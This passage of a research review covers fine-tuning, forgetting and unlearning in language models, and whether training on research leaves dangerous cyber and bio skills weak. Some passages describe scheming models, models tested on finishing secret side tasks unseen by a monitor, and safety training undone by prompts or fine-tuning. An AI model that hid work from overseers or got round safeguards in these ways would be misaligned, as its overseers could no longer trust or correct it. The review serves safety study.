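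Luo and colleagues tested the two rules over a tenfold range of learning rates. The behaviour curves lined up when plotted against ηt, and the representation curves lined up when plotted against η²t. Late in the run, the weights' distance from the parent also grew in proportion to √t, as expected from random drift.

Another test used a loss that stopped pushing down tokens that were already very improbable. The share of deleted rules in the output levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on exactly the same schedule, so continued suppression didn't cause the decay. A penalty for moving away from the parent's weights delayed or prevented the decay without affecting the suppression. Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero and is common in fine-tuning, made the representations decay earlier when it was strong enough.

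The relearning results mostly agreed with the probes. The researchers retrained saved copies on the full grammar and counted the steps until the deleted rules had nearly returned to their original share. Copies saved after suppression but before decay relearned the upper three levels much faster than a network with random weights could learn them. Copies saved after the decay relearned only the top level faster. Slow relearning does not prove erasure, though, because relearning had already slowed while the probes still found the representations intact. Fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, and retraining had to undo that first. The lowest level took longer to relearn than to learn from random weights at every stage, because a new network learns it in very few steps.

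### The bilingual test and its limits

Luo and colleagues repeated the study with real text. They built documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, using machine translation to supply the other language, and trained a 34-million-parameter model on them for 100,000 steps. They then trained it on English alone.

French disappeared from the model's writing well before step 100. To see whether the model still processed French, the researchers compared its activations for real sentences with those for the same sentences with their words shuffled. If the activations look alike, the model no longer registers what makes the sentence coherent. For French, they began to look alike only after about step 100.

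They then retrained copies on both languages. The copy from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Copies from step 1,000 onwards needed nearly as much retraining as a model trained only on English, which itself learned French faster than a model with random weights. By the end of the English-only training, a relevant French context helped the model predict French hardly more than unrelated French sentences did. Results were similar for English and Turkish, which share less structure than English and French.

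Most of the advantage in relearning French had gone after a thousand steps of this run, which is about 33 million tokens, or 1% of the text used in pretraining. In the grammar, the delay between suppression and decay was far longer. So the evidence that behaviour is lost before the underlying ability decays is much stronger than the evidence for any particular length of delay.

The set-up also limits how far the results generalize. In the main experiments, the fine-tuning data was a narrower slice of the pretraining data, while most developers fine-tune a model to add something. The researchers used only SFT, and the models they trained themselves were tiny. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use one style of indentation or string formatting, and found a similar separation only "in limited cases". They suggest that models whose abilities return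 after fine-tuning, or after training meant to remove a skill, are in the period between suppression and decay. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured where a large model is in that period.

### Forgetting that partly reverses itself

Palit and colleagues studied the more usual case in which the model learns something new. Like Zheng and colleagues, they used invented people. The model first learned about two groups, with the answers for each group drawn from a separate set, such as a list of cities. It then learned about new people whose answers all came from the second group's set.

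Recall of the second group declined only gradually. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and then declined slowly. The recovery occurred even though those people no longer appeared in the training data. When the new answers came from both sets, recall of both groups declined slowly without collapsing.

The collapse resembles the example of the European cities. Questions about home towns all have the same form, so the model's internal states for them have a large part in common. Early in training, every new fact pushes this common part towards the new answers, and the states for old facts shift with it. The recovery comes from a step inside the network that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. If the part that identifies an individual has length 1, adding a common shift of length 3 at right angles to it reduces its share of the state's length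 from 1 to 1/√10, or about 0.32. At first this helps, because the individual parts of the new facts point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new people individually, a large shift weakens those parts, so further training reduces the shift and the old facts become readable again.

Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the old answers' scores from each answer's score. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The slow decline comes from changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and don't reverse. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper, so some of the extra forgetting at high rates may be temporary.

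They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, on new facts and tracked its recall of old facts it had answered correctly. When the new facts were random details about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then eroded, as before. When they were the manufacturers of real products, which the model didn't already know, recall never recovered, even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the hints a product gives about its maker. A car model suggests a car company, so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it.

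In both cases, removing the single largest component of the change in each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts. The experiment covers one model, and the two kinds of new fact differ in other ways, but the products show that further training can't be relied on to undo the damage.

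### Recovery in specialised models

Several methods restore the general ability of specialised models, but they differ in how much they reveal about the fine-tuned weights. In the study that found an average fall of 33 points, Tang, Hua and colleagues had each fine-tuned model answer a question, then gave the question and answer to the parent model, which wrote the final reply. They define recovery as the share of the score gap between the two models that this procedure closes. If the parent scores 75 and the fine-tuned model 45, a combined score of 72 is a recovery of 90%.

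Recovery averaged 94.2% across 11 results for general abilities, including 116.2% on the planning test, where the combination beat both models. The procedure also kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning.

The 94.2% shows that the parent can use a specialist's answer without copying most of its faults, but it is not evidence about the fine-tuned weights, because the parent alone would score 100% on this measure. The model that writes the final reply doesn't have to be the parent. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a proprietary Google model, made smaller errors in estimating nutrition when it could read the answers of a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model than either model made alone.

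HyperRepair, a method from Tang, Wang and colleagues, gives more direct evidence because it leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged. A side network about 0.13% of the model's size reads the model's internal activations and corrects the final ones before the output. A gate weakens the correction for questions from the specialised domain, and the repaired models kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score on their specialised domains.

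The most revealing cases are the models trained to recognise what a user wants from a short request. Their scores on mathematics and programming, in per cent, were:

| Model and test | Parent | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (MATH) | 39.3 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 1.8 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming (MBPP) | 63.8 | 0.0 | 23.2 |
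| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics (MATH) | 19.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming (HumanEval) | 36.6 | 12.2 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming (MBPP) | 47.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 |

The fine-tuned Qwen model would have appeared to know no mathematics if tested. The side network, with about 10 million parameters, is too small to be a likely source of most of the recovered skill, so the fine-tuned model probably still held it. This is less surprising because LoRA had left the parent's weights unchanged. The same experiment could give a different result on a model with every weight retrained.

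Some of the recovery is also new learning. The researchers trained their repairs on general questions and their correct answers, and the repaired Qwen models beat the parent model by as much as 19 points on one multiple-choice test. The remaining gaps, especially in programming, could exist because the ability was erased or because the correction was too small to restore it.

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, edit the fine-tuned weights. They subtract the parent model's weights to isolate the change made by fine-tuning, then split the change in each weight matrix into components ordered by size. They add back to the parent only the components above a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.9 times the median size. They reason that the new skill sits in a few large components, while the random noise of training is spread over many small ones.

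They fine-tuned two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on seven tasks each and tested every result on nine other benchmarks. Scores fell by at least 3 points in 30 of the 126 cases. On average, the repair recovered 80.9% of those losses while keeping 73.1% of the gains on other benchmarks and 97.3% of the accuracy on the new task. As with the parent that rewrites answers, the recovery can't show that the ability survived in the fine-tuned weights, because the method rebuilds the model from the parent. Discarding the whole change would recover all of the lost ability. But the recovery does show that most of the damage came from changes the new task didn't need.

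The damage from fine-tuning isn't always in the same place. Abro and Tahir recovered abilities by keeping the largest components and discarding the small ones, while Palit and colleagues recovered old facts by discarding the largest. A repair that works after one kind of fine-tuning may therefore fail after another, and its failure wouldn't show that the ability was erased.

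## Whether research training by itself leaves dangerous skills weak

Forgetting would be useful if it left a model good at AI safety research and bad at hacking or weapons work. The evidence suggests that research training alone doesn't produce such a model. Anthropic did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity, but the model still became far better at attacking software than its predecessor.

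### The case for uneven abilities

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue for models with uneven abilities. They expect developers to eventually hand AI systems virtually all the work of building and aligning new systems, along with the strategic decisions about risk. People could no longer check most of this work, so the systems would have to be trustworthy and competent at tasks with no clear right answer.

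Greenblatt and Stastny think the handover is safest when the models are only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker models are less likely to be scheming, which means pretending to share their developer's goals while pursuing others. They are also easier to oversee and could do less damage if they proved untrustworthy or were stolen. A stronger model would work faster, but if people need several months to prepare the handover, it should matter little whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times as fast as a person.

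The developer has to wait until the model's weakest necessary skill is good enough. Suppose safety research requires at least 7 out of 10 in each of engineering, strategic judgement and conceptual reasoning, and a model scores 7, 5 and 4. If general progress adds one point to every skill each year, the model is ready after three years, when its engineering has reached 10. If targeted training raises only the two weak skills, the model is ready with its engineering still at 7. Any dangerous skill that grows along with engineering will then also be weaker when the model takes over the research.

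Greenblatt and Stastny want AI to get better sooner at working on messy conceptual problems, anticipating safety problems, making strategic decisions when feedback is poor, and weighing evidence. A developer could train these skills with RL on safety research tasks. It could also push one narrow skill very far, such as writing proofs in the branches of mathematics that a formal approach to safety needs.

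Greenblatt and Stastny want dangerous abilities to arrive later than research abilities, which is a weaker aim than a model that is strong at research and weak at dangerous tasks. They don't claim that research training would reduce dangerous abilities. They also expect the AI to deal with outside threats such as foreign adversaries and terrorists after the handover, and a model that knew little about attacks would probably be bad at defending against them. A research model without dangerous skills therefore fits better at an earlier stage, when AI systems do much of the research but people still make the decisions and run the defences.

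Greenblatt and Stastny also warn that taking over safety research might require a model to learn new subjects as efficiently as the best human experts. Such a model could train on far more material than a person could read in a lifetime, so it might quickly become superhuman in many fields, including dangerous ones. They tentatively think safety research doesn't require such efficient learning, but they call the question unclear.

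### Whether safety research and AI development need the same skills

Critics of the proposal object that the same weaknesses in current models hold back both safety research and general AI development. The models judge evidence poorly, struggle with messy conceptual problems and do unreliable work when the answer can't be checked. A method that fixed any of these would speed up all AI development, leaving less time for work that more AI labour can't hurry, such as campaigning for a pause or finding ways to verify how much computing power a country is using. The method could also spread. Asking a model to think step by step looked like a small trick for getting better answers, but it helped lead to today's reasoning models.

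Greenblatt and Stastny accept part of this. They say some general acceleration may be unavoidable, and they mostly advise against work that makes models more generally useful. They prefer narrower targets, such as the skills used in philosophy. Critics doubt that anyone can train those skills alone, because a method that made a model better at philosophy would probably also improve its reasoning about other questions without clear answers.

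The transfer experiments described earlier partly support both sides. RL on mathematics improved programming in one study but had little effect on logic in another. Neither study trained conceptual reasoning, which is harder to score.

Another reply to the critics is that outside researchers are unlikely to speed up AI development much, because companies already spend billions of dollars on it. The critics answer that this conflicts with the claim that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve because laboratories have neglected it. If a skill that matters for AI development is still easy to improve, improving it would speed up that development. The two claims are consistent only if conceptual reasoning matters much more for safety research than for AI development, which is the point in dispute.

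Critics also question whether limited ability is what delays handing research over to models. A developer would need to trust a model before letting it do research that nobody can check, and current models are sometimes sycophantic or dishonest. If developers need longer to establish that trust than to make models capable, making them capable sooner gains little. Greenblatt and Stastny mostly assume that the developer has dealt with scheming separately, so their case depends on that work succeeding.

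Tests of a recent model show that abilities can be uneven, but the pattern is the opposite of what the proposal needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its test results, includes METR's findings. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier public Claude models in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but it fell short of expert level in open-ended research and in judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model is especially strong where success has a clear, continuous measure and feedback is plentiful.

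Success is easy to check in much of cybersecurity, since an attack either reads the protected file or it doesn't. This makes RL easier to apply to hacking than to the conceptual side of safety research, so without special effort, a developer is likely to get a model whose dangerous skills are stronger than its research judgement.

Improving that judgement could also increase the danger from biological weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon, partly because its open-ended ideas and strategic judgement were weak. Greenblatt and Stastny want to bring forward similar skills. A model that acquired them through safety research might use them just as well in biology, and would then lack the weaknesses that helped keep Mythos 5.1 below Anthropic's threshold.

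Research ability can itself be dangerous. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that could replace all of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. A model able to automate safety research might well cross it. Realistically, one can hope only for a model that is weak at other dangerous tasks, such as hacking and weapons work.

### How close the dangerous skills are to research

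The simplest way to try to get a model that is good at research but weak at dangerous skills is to train it only on research and let its other skills fade. Under the first-order rule, research training directly harms another skill only if the gradients for the two point in opposing directions. Hacking and weapons development each combine several abilities, some that research uses constantly and others that it rarely uses.

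| Ability | Use in AI research | Use in a dangerous task | Likely direct effect of research training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out why unfamiliar code misbehaves | Debugging experiments | Finding software flaws | Stronger |
| Carrying out a long plan and recovering from errors | Running experiments | Moving through a computer network | Stronger |
| Making predictions from a small, misleading dataset | Building and testing models | Predicting what a biological sequence will do | Stronger |
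| Turning a memory error into control of a program | Rare | Building a working exploit | Small |
| Practical laboratory technique | Rare | Producing a biological agent | Small |

The last column is a judgement based on the earlier transfer results, but tests of Claude models support parts of it. In one test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model predicts which modified shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. Anthropic treats the test as an early sign of abilities that could matter for new biological weapons. Opus 5 matched or beat the stronger Mythos 5 in every version of the test. In the two versions where it did better, it had dealt more decisively with misleading training data, an ordinary skill in machine learning research.

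Dangerous skills that research training rarely exercises may weaken over a long training run, but they won't necessarily, and the methods that protect general ability would protect them too.

Training harshly and accepting the damage is a poor alternative. A research model has to follow instructions, which is among the abilities that harsh training damages most, and even a large loss of dangerous skill could mean that the skill was suppressed rather than removed.

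Gains in shared abilities can also outweigh losses in specialised ones. Suppose a successful attack requires a model to find a flaw and then exploit it, and the overall success rate is the product of the two rates. If general training raises the rate of finding flaws from 38.5% to 79.4%, the overall success rate falls only if the rate of exploiting them drops by more than half. Those percentages come from Anthropic's tests of successive Claude models, described below, in which the rate of exploiting flaws also rose.

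### Claude models without deliberate cyber training

Anthropic has tried two ways of limiting cyber skill. While training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, it experimented with reducing certain cyber abilities and keeping the rest, The Decoder reported. For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, released in May and July, it held back training focused on cybersecurity, according to Quartz (2026). Most of the published figures concern the models that went without this training.

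The effect of the reduction in Opus 4.7 is hard to judge. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi read the model's system card as showing general abilities ahead of Opus 4.6 and cyber skill about level with it. A modest reduction would produce this pattern, but a small upgrade might not have moved the cyber tests much anyway. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would need a second Opus 4.7, trained in the same way but without the reduction. Any restraint was also short-lived, because thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, rated the next model better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.7.

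There is much more evidence on Opus 5. Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and any such skill probably came from general improvement. It tested the model with its safeguards switched off. In a test based on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that hunts for bugs in open-source software, models had to find a flaw in one of about 830 targets without hints and then exploit it as far as they could. The lowest score above zero required a crash involving a memory error, and full marks required taking control of the program. In other tests, the model had to produce working attacks for known flaws in the Firefox browser (Firefox 147) or in the part of Chrome that runs web page code (ExploitBench). CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with many stages.

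| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap that Opus 5 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

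The last column shows how much of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 was closed by Opus 5. It closed nearly all of the gap in finding flaws, and between a third and three-quarters in the tests of exploitation and multi-stage attacks. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic described the remaining gap as deliberate, a result of not training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at AI research. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark results, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. On six automated research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a language model, Opus 5 did better on three, about the same on one and worse on two. Its research ability is near the top of the range and its exploitation ability is weaker, which makes it the closest published case to the model the proposal describes.

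The weakness was relative, however. Opus 5 produced six times as many full exploits in the Firefox test as Opus 4.8, released eight weeks earlier, and about fifty times as many in ExploitBench. It was also better at the specialised step of turning partial successes into full exploits. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 did this with 13% of its partial successes, Opus 5 with 60% and Mythos 5 with 98%. If training without cyber tasks had let the skill fade, this rate should have fallen between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

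The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found Opus 5's cyber ability similar to that of Mythos 5. It tested an early version of Opus 5 on breaking into a series of simulated networks. The model completed an attack on one company network in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. On a harder network that no model had completed, it got one step further than any previous attempt but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The Institute judged that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them. The simulated networks contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so breaking into them depended less on inventing new exploits. They also had no defenders responding to the attack.

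Opus 5 also improved in biology. It scored 0.59 on a test of virology questions with images, compared with 0.47 for Opus 4.8 and 0.56 for Mythos 5. Human experts averaged 0.22.

### Why this is not a controlled experiment

To measure the effect of leaving out cyber training, Anthropic would have to give two copies of the same pretrained model the same research training and add cyber tasks for only one. It would need to repeat this with several pairs, check that the models in each pair were equally good at research, and then train both briefly on exploitation to see whether the gap in cyber skills closed quickly. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are separate models from different product lines, and they may differ in size, data and many details of training. Comparing them also can't show the effect of withholding cyber training unless Mythos 5 received such training, which Anthropic's description of Opus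 5 doesn't establish.

A model can have a good deal of exposure to a dangerous skill without deliberate training in it. Opus 5 learned from public web pages, which include a great deal of writing about security, and from text that other models generated. Ordinary coding practice includes fixing bugs that cause crashes. A developer would have to remove this material from the data to find out what a model can do without it.

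The gap in exploitation may reflect a general weakness at long tasks. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi points out that on ExploitGym, another test of turning flaws into attacks, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour one. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in a protein design project with a 24-hour limit, which asked for 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a closely related one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run with an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 and gave up on avoiding the related protein, while the other delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. Anthropic attributes this to the model endlessly checking its own work. There were only three runs, but such a habit would hurt a long exploit attempt as much as a long protein project, with or without cyber training.

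The OSS-Fuzz test may overstate the contrast between finding flaws and exploiting them. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and the later Mythos 5.1 all found flaws in 79% to 80% of targets, although Mythos 5.1 was much better at exploiting them. The remaining targets may have been too hard for any of the three, which would hide real differences in finding flaws. The exploit counts are also small. If two models were equally good, their 17 full exploits would split at least as unevenly as 13 to 4 about 5% of the time, assuming that successes are independent. The larger Firefox counts give better evidence of a gap.

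Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 supports a firmer conclusion, because Anthropic says it held back cyber training from both. The large rise in cyber skill between them therefore can't come from a decision to start training on cyber tasks. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5 was also not optimised for cybersecurity. It was less capable at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 and produced no full exploits in ExploitBench. Among these three models, cyber skill rose with general ability.

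### Later models and other laboratories

The gap between research and exploitation was wider in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 produced 245 full exploits from 250 attempts in the Firefox test, 222 from 410 in ExploitBench and 17 in OSS-Fuzz, compared with 131, 99 and 4 for Opus 5. Yet the two models scored almost the same on Anthropic's combined index, at 162.0 and 160.7.

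Opus 5 even did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 on CoBench, which tests research engineering on problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. The model sees the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at a past date, and has to find the cause of a fault. Mythos 5.1 tends to investigate for less time, and Anthropic's staff find it somewhat more useful for this kind of work, so the company suspects that the test understates the model's ability. The two models still differed far more in exploitation skill than in research skill. A developer can therefore build a model with similar research ability but much less skill at exploitation, though these figures don't show what training produced the difference.

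A laboratory would also want a research model to lack the skill of hiding work from an overseer. In tests where a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Opus 5 succeeded less often than Mythos Preview, an earlier model that scored lower on general ability. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as Mythos Preview on one test but did no better on another. This skill, too, can lag behind general ability in one model and catch up in the next.

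The Decoder reported that on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest set of cyber tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.4% of the time and its successor, GPT-5.5, 71.4%. Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, within the margin of error of GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill, but the model was also less capable in general than Mythos Preview, so the 20-point difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the reduction. The OpenAI scores show that cyber skill can rise quickly from one general model to the next, but they don't separate general improvement from the effect of any training on cyber tasks.

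Anthropic didn't treat the missing training as sufficient protection. Because Opus 5 sometimes performed nearly as well as Mythos 5, the company gave it nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use. One system monitors the model's internal activity and flags suspicious requests, and a second model helps decide whether to block them. The main exception is that Opus 5 may look for flaws in source code, since programmers need this to write secure software. A research model also has to write and check a great deal of code, which is a reason not to remove this skill from it.

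Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic gets a similar result for it by switching models. On most of its products, when the safeguards flag a cyber request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the safeguards triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Ordinary users get a strong research model with weak cyber skills, but the weights still contain all of Mythos 5.1's abilities. Switching models gives no protection if someone steals the weights, or if the model misuses its cyber skills in a setting where the safeguards are off.

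## Removing a chosen skill after pretraining

Research training doesn't seem to weaken dangerous skills by itself, so a developer who wants them gone has to remove them deliberately. Unlearning is training meant to remove a chosen body of knowledge or skill while keeping the rest. It relies on the same interference that causes ordinary forgetting. Current methods can lower scores on tests of hazardous knowledge almost to the guessing rate, while average scores on general tests fall by a point or two. But the model also gets worse at the most closely related harmless subjects, and a short round of retraining brings back most of the lost knowledge. More durable removal has so far taken most of the compute needed to train a new model.

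### The argument for limiting what a model knows

In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), Stephen Casper argues that a model in a high-stakes role should know only what its job requires. He points out that models keep abilities their developers have tried to train away. Users find prompts that bring those abilities out, and fine-tuning on as few as ten examples has undone a model's safety training. Limiting what the model knows would also help with failures that nobody has thought to test for, such as a hidden trigger planted in the training data, because those failures can't involve abilities the model lacks.

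A developer can scope a model passively, by specifying what it should keep and letting everything else fade, or actively, by specifying what to remove. Training a model only on research in the hope that its hacking skills fade would be passive scoping. Casper expects ordinary fine-tuning to be bad at passive scoping, because it acts only on the model's outputs and large pretrained models resist forgetting. This agrees with the evidence that fine-tuning suppresses an ability before it erases it. He expects the same weakness in unlearning methods that only fine-tune the outputs.

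Casper also lists what a good method should achieve. To check that a model knows nothing useful to bioterrorists, he would question it in languages with little training data, try prompts designed to get around its training, fine-tune it on a little related biology, and give it relevant papers to read. The model should still pass a school biology exam.

The test with the papers is a problem for a research model, whose job includes reading papers and doing something new with them. Casper would let the model look things up and draw simple conclusions in the forbidden field, but not do new work there. A model that can do new work in permitted fields after reading about them may well be able to do the same in the forbidden one.

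One reader of the post objected that coding ability isn't just a list of facts, and the post now treats skills as a separate target for removal, alongside knowledge and tendencies such as dishonesty. Most of the experiments below remove knowledge, but exploiting software flaws is largely a skill.

### Raising the loss on the data to forget

Unlearning needs two sets of data. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. The developer gives each set its own loss and trains on both together. Gradient difference, one of the simplest methods, minimises this total:

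L = −L_forget + α L_retain

Both terms use the ordinary next-token loss. The minus sign reverses training on the forget set, so each step lowers the probability of the correct next token in that data. The coefficient α sets the weight of the retain set. With α = 0, the method becomes plain gradient ascent on the forget set, with no term to preserve performance on the retain set.

The first-order rule shows when this can work. If g_F and g_R are the gradients of the forget and retain losses, one step moves the weights by η(g_F − α g_R), and the losses change by approximately:

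change in forget loss ≈ η (|g_F|² − α g_F · g_R)

change in retain loss ≈ η (g_F · g_R − α |g_R|²)

The developer wants to raise the forget loss without raising the retain loss. If the gradients are opposed or at right angles, any positive α works. If they are aligned, α must lie between (g_F · g_R) / |g_R|² and |g_F|² / (g_F · g_R). The table shows this range when the retain gradient is (3, 1). The last column gives the largest rise in the forget loss possible without raising the retain loss, as a share of the rise under plain gradient ascent.

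| Forget gradient | Cosine with the retain gradient | Usable range of α | Largest harmless rise in forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 3) | 0 | Any positive value | 100% |
| (1, 3) | 0.60 | 0.60 to 1.67 | 64% |
| (2, 1) | 0.99 | 0.700 to 0.714 | 2% |

The share in the last column equals 1 − cos²φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients. It is therefore almost impossible to remove a skill this way without damaging a useful one that depends on nearly the same weight changes. Debugging and finding exploitable flaws may have closely aligned gradients (see the first section), in which case unlearning one will tend to weaken the other. This result, like the rest of the first-order rule, describes single steps and may not hold over a whole run.

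Another problem is that the forget loss can rise without limit. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used gradient difference to remove the Korean. At the highest learning rate they tried, the loss rose from 3.5 to 35.1 on Korean but only from 4.94 to 5.08 on English. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 12.4. At 35.1, the model gives the right Korean token a typical probability below one in a thousand trillion. It can hardly assign such low probabilities to the right tokens so consistently without retaining some information about which tokens are right, so it behaves very differently from a model that never saw Korean.

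The maximum-entropy method avoids this by training the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set, instead of lowering the correct token's probability without limit. In the same experiment, it raised the loss on Korean to 12.4 and left the loss on English at 4.99.

Even so, the results can be sensitive to the learning rate. Lee and colleagues also trained a 300-million-parameter model on arithmetic and tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. With gradient difference at a learning rate of 7e-6, the model still got 83% of the multiplication and division problems right. At 8e-6 it got 1.5% right. At 2e-5 it got none right, but its score on addition and subtraction had fallen from 87.5% to 18%.

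### Scrambling the model's internal activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on a model's internal activations instead of its outputs. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it along with a test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Experts wrote four-option questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry about knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or forms part of something dangerous, and left out sensitive details. One version of the paper counts 4,157 questions, but the ICML 2024 version has 3,668, so scores in different papers may not come from the same test.

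RMU picks one layer of the network and uses the activations there in both losses:

L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α L_retain

Here h(t) is the activation for token t in the model being trained, and h₀(t) is the activation for the same token in a frozen copy of the parent. The vector u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets the length of the target activation. On hazardous text, the forget loss pulls every activation towards the same large, meaningless vector, which the later layers can't use. On ordinary text, the retain loss keeps the activations where they were.

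The method changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. Li, Pan and colleagues chose the seventh layer in two models and the fifteenth in a third, and trained for at most 500 batches. Their first version pushed activations in a direction intended to represent a novice's knowledge. They dropped it after finding that the effect depended on the size of the activations and not on their direction.

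For the forget set, they used the biology papers behind the biosecurity questions and GitHub documents on the cybersecurity topics. They never trained on the test questions. The retain set was Wikipedia text. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

The table gives scores before and after unlearning, with three older methods for comparison. The first three score columns are percentages, and guessing would score 25%. MT-Bench rates the model's conversation from 1 to 10.

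| Model and method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 63.7 → 59.5 | 44.0 → 39.5 | 58.1 → 44.7 | 7.33 → 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 63.7 → 43.8 | 44.0 → 39.3 | 58.1 → 51.2 | 7.33 → 1.43 |
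| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 63.7 → 50.2 | 44.0 → 35.0 | 58.1 → 40.7 | 7.33 → 5.48 |

By the ceiling formula, RMU reduced the share of biosecurity questions that Zephyr could answer without guessing from about 52% to 8%, and the share of MMLU questions from 44% to 43%. LLMU, which raises the forget loss, harmed general ability far more than hazardous knowledge and left the model unable to hold a conversation. That result depends partly on the settings, because gradient difference preserved most of the general ability in later experiments.

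The test measures knowledge with multiple-choice questions and doesn't require the model to carry out an attack, so it can't show whether unlearning would lower the counts of working exploits described in the previous section. Zephyr's cybersecurity knowledge was also modest before unlearning, enough to answer about 25% of the questions without guessing.

### Which neighbouring subjects fall

The average MMLU score fell by only one point, but the losses were larger in subjects close to the removed knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues found that Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and college computer science but did much worse in virology and computer security. Because the last two are only two of MMLU's 57 subjects, a 30-point fall in each would lower the average over subjects by about one point if nothing else changed.

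They also tested RMU on ordinary subjects, removing one from Zephyr and checking a related one that it should have kept.

| Subject removed | Score on that subject | Related subject to keep | Score on related subject | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |

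Removing law from Zephyr reduced the share of jurisprudence questions it could answer without guessing by about three-quarters. The paper describes the change in mathematics as small, but Zephyr's mathematics score was already close to the guessing rate. By the ceiling formula, the share of mathematics questions it could answer without guessing fell by more than half, from about 13% to 6%. The share for econometrics fell by about a fifth.

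Lee and colleagues found a similar result for arithmetic in small models. Gradient difference and maximum entropy removed almost all multiplication and division ability and lowered addition and subtraction scores by 6 to 8 points. RMU lowered those scores by 26 points and left 6.8% of the multiplication and division ability.

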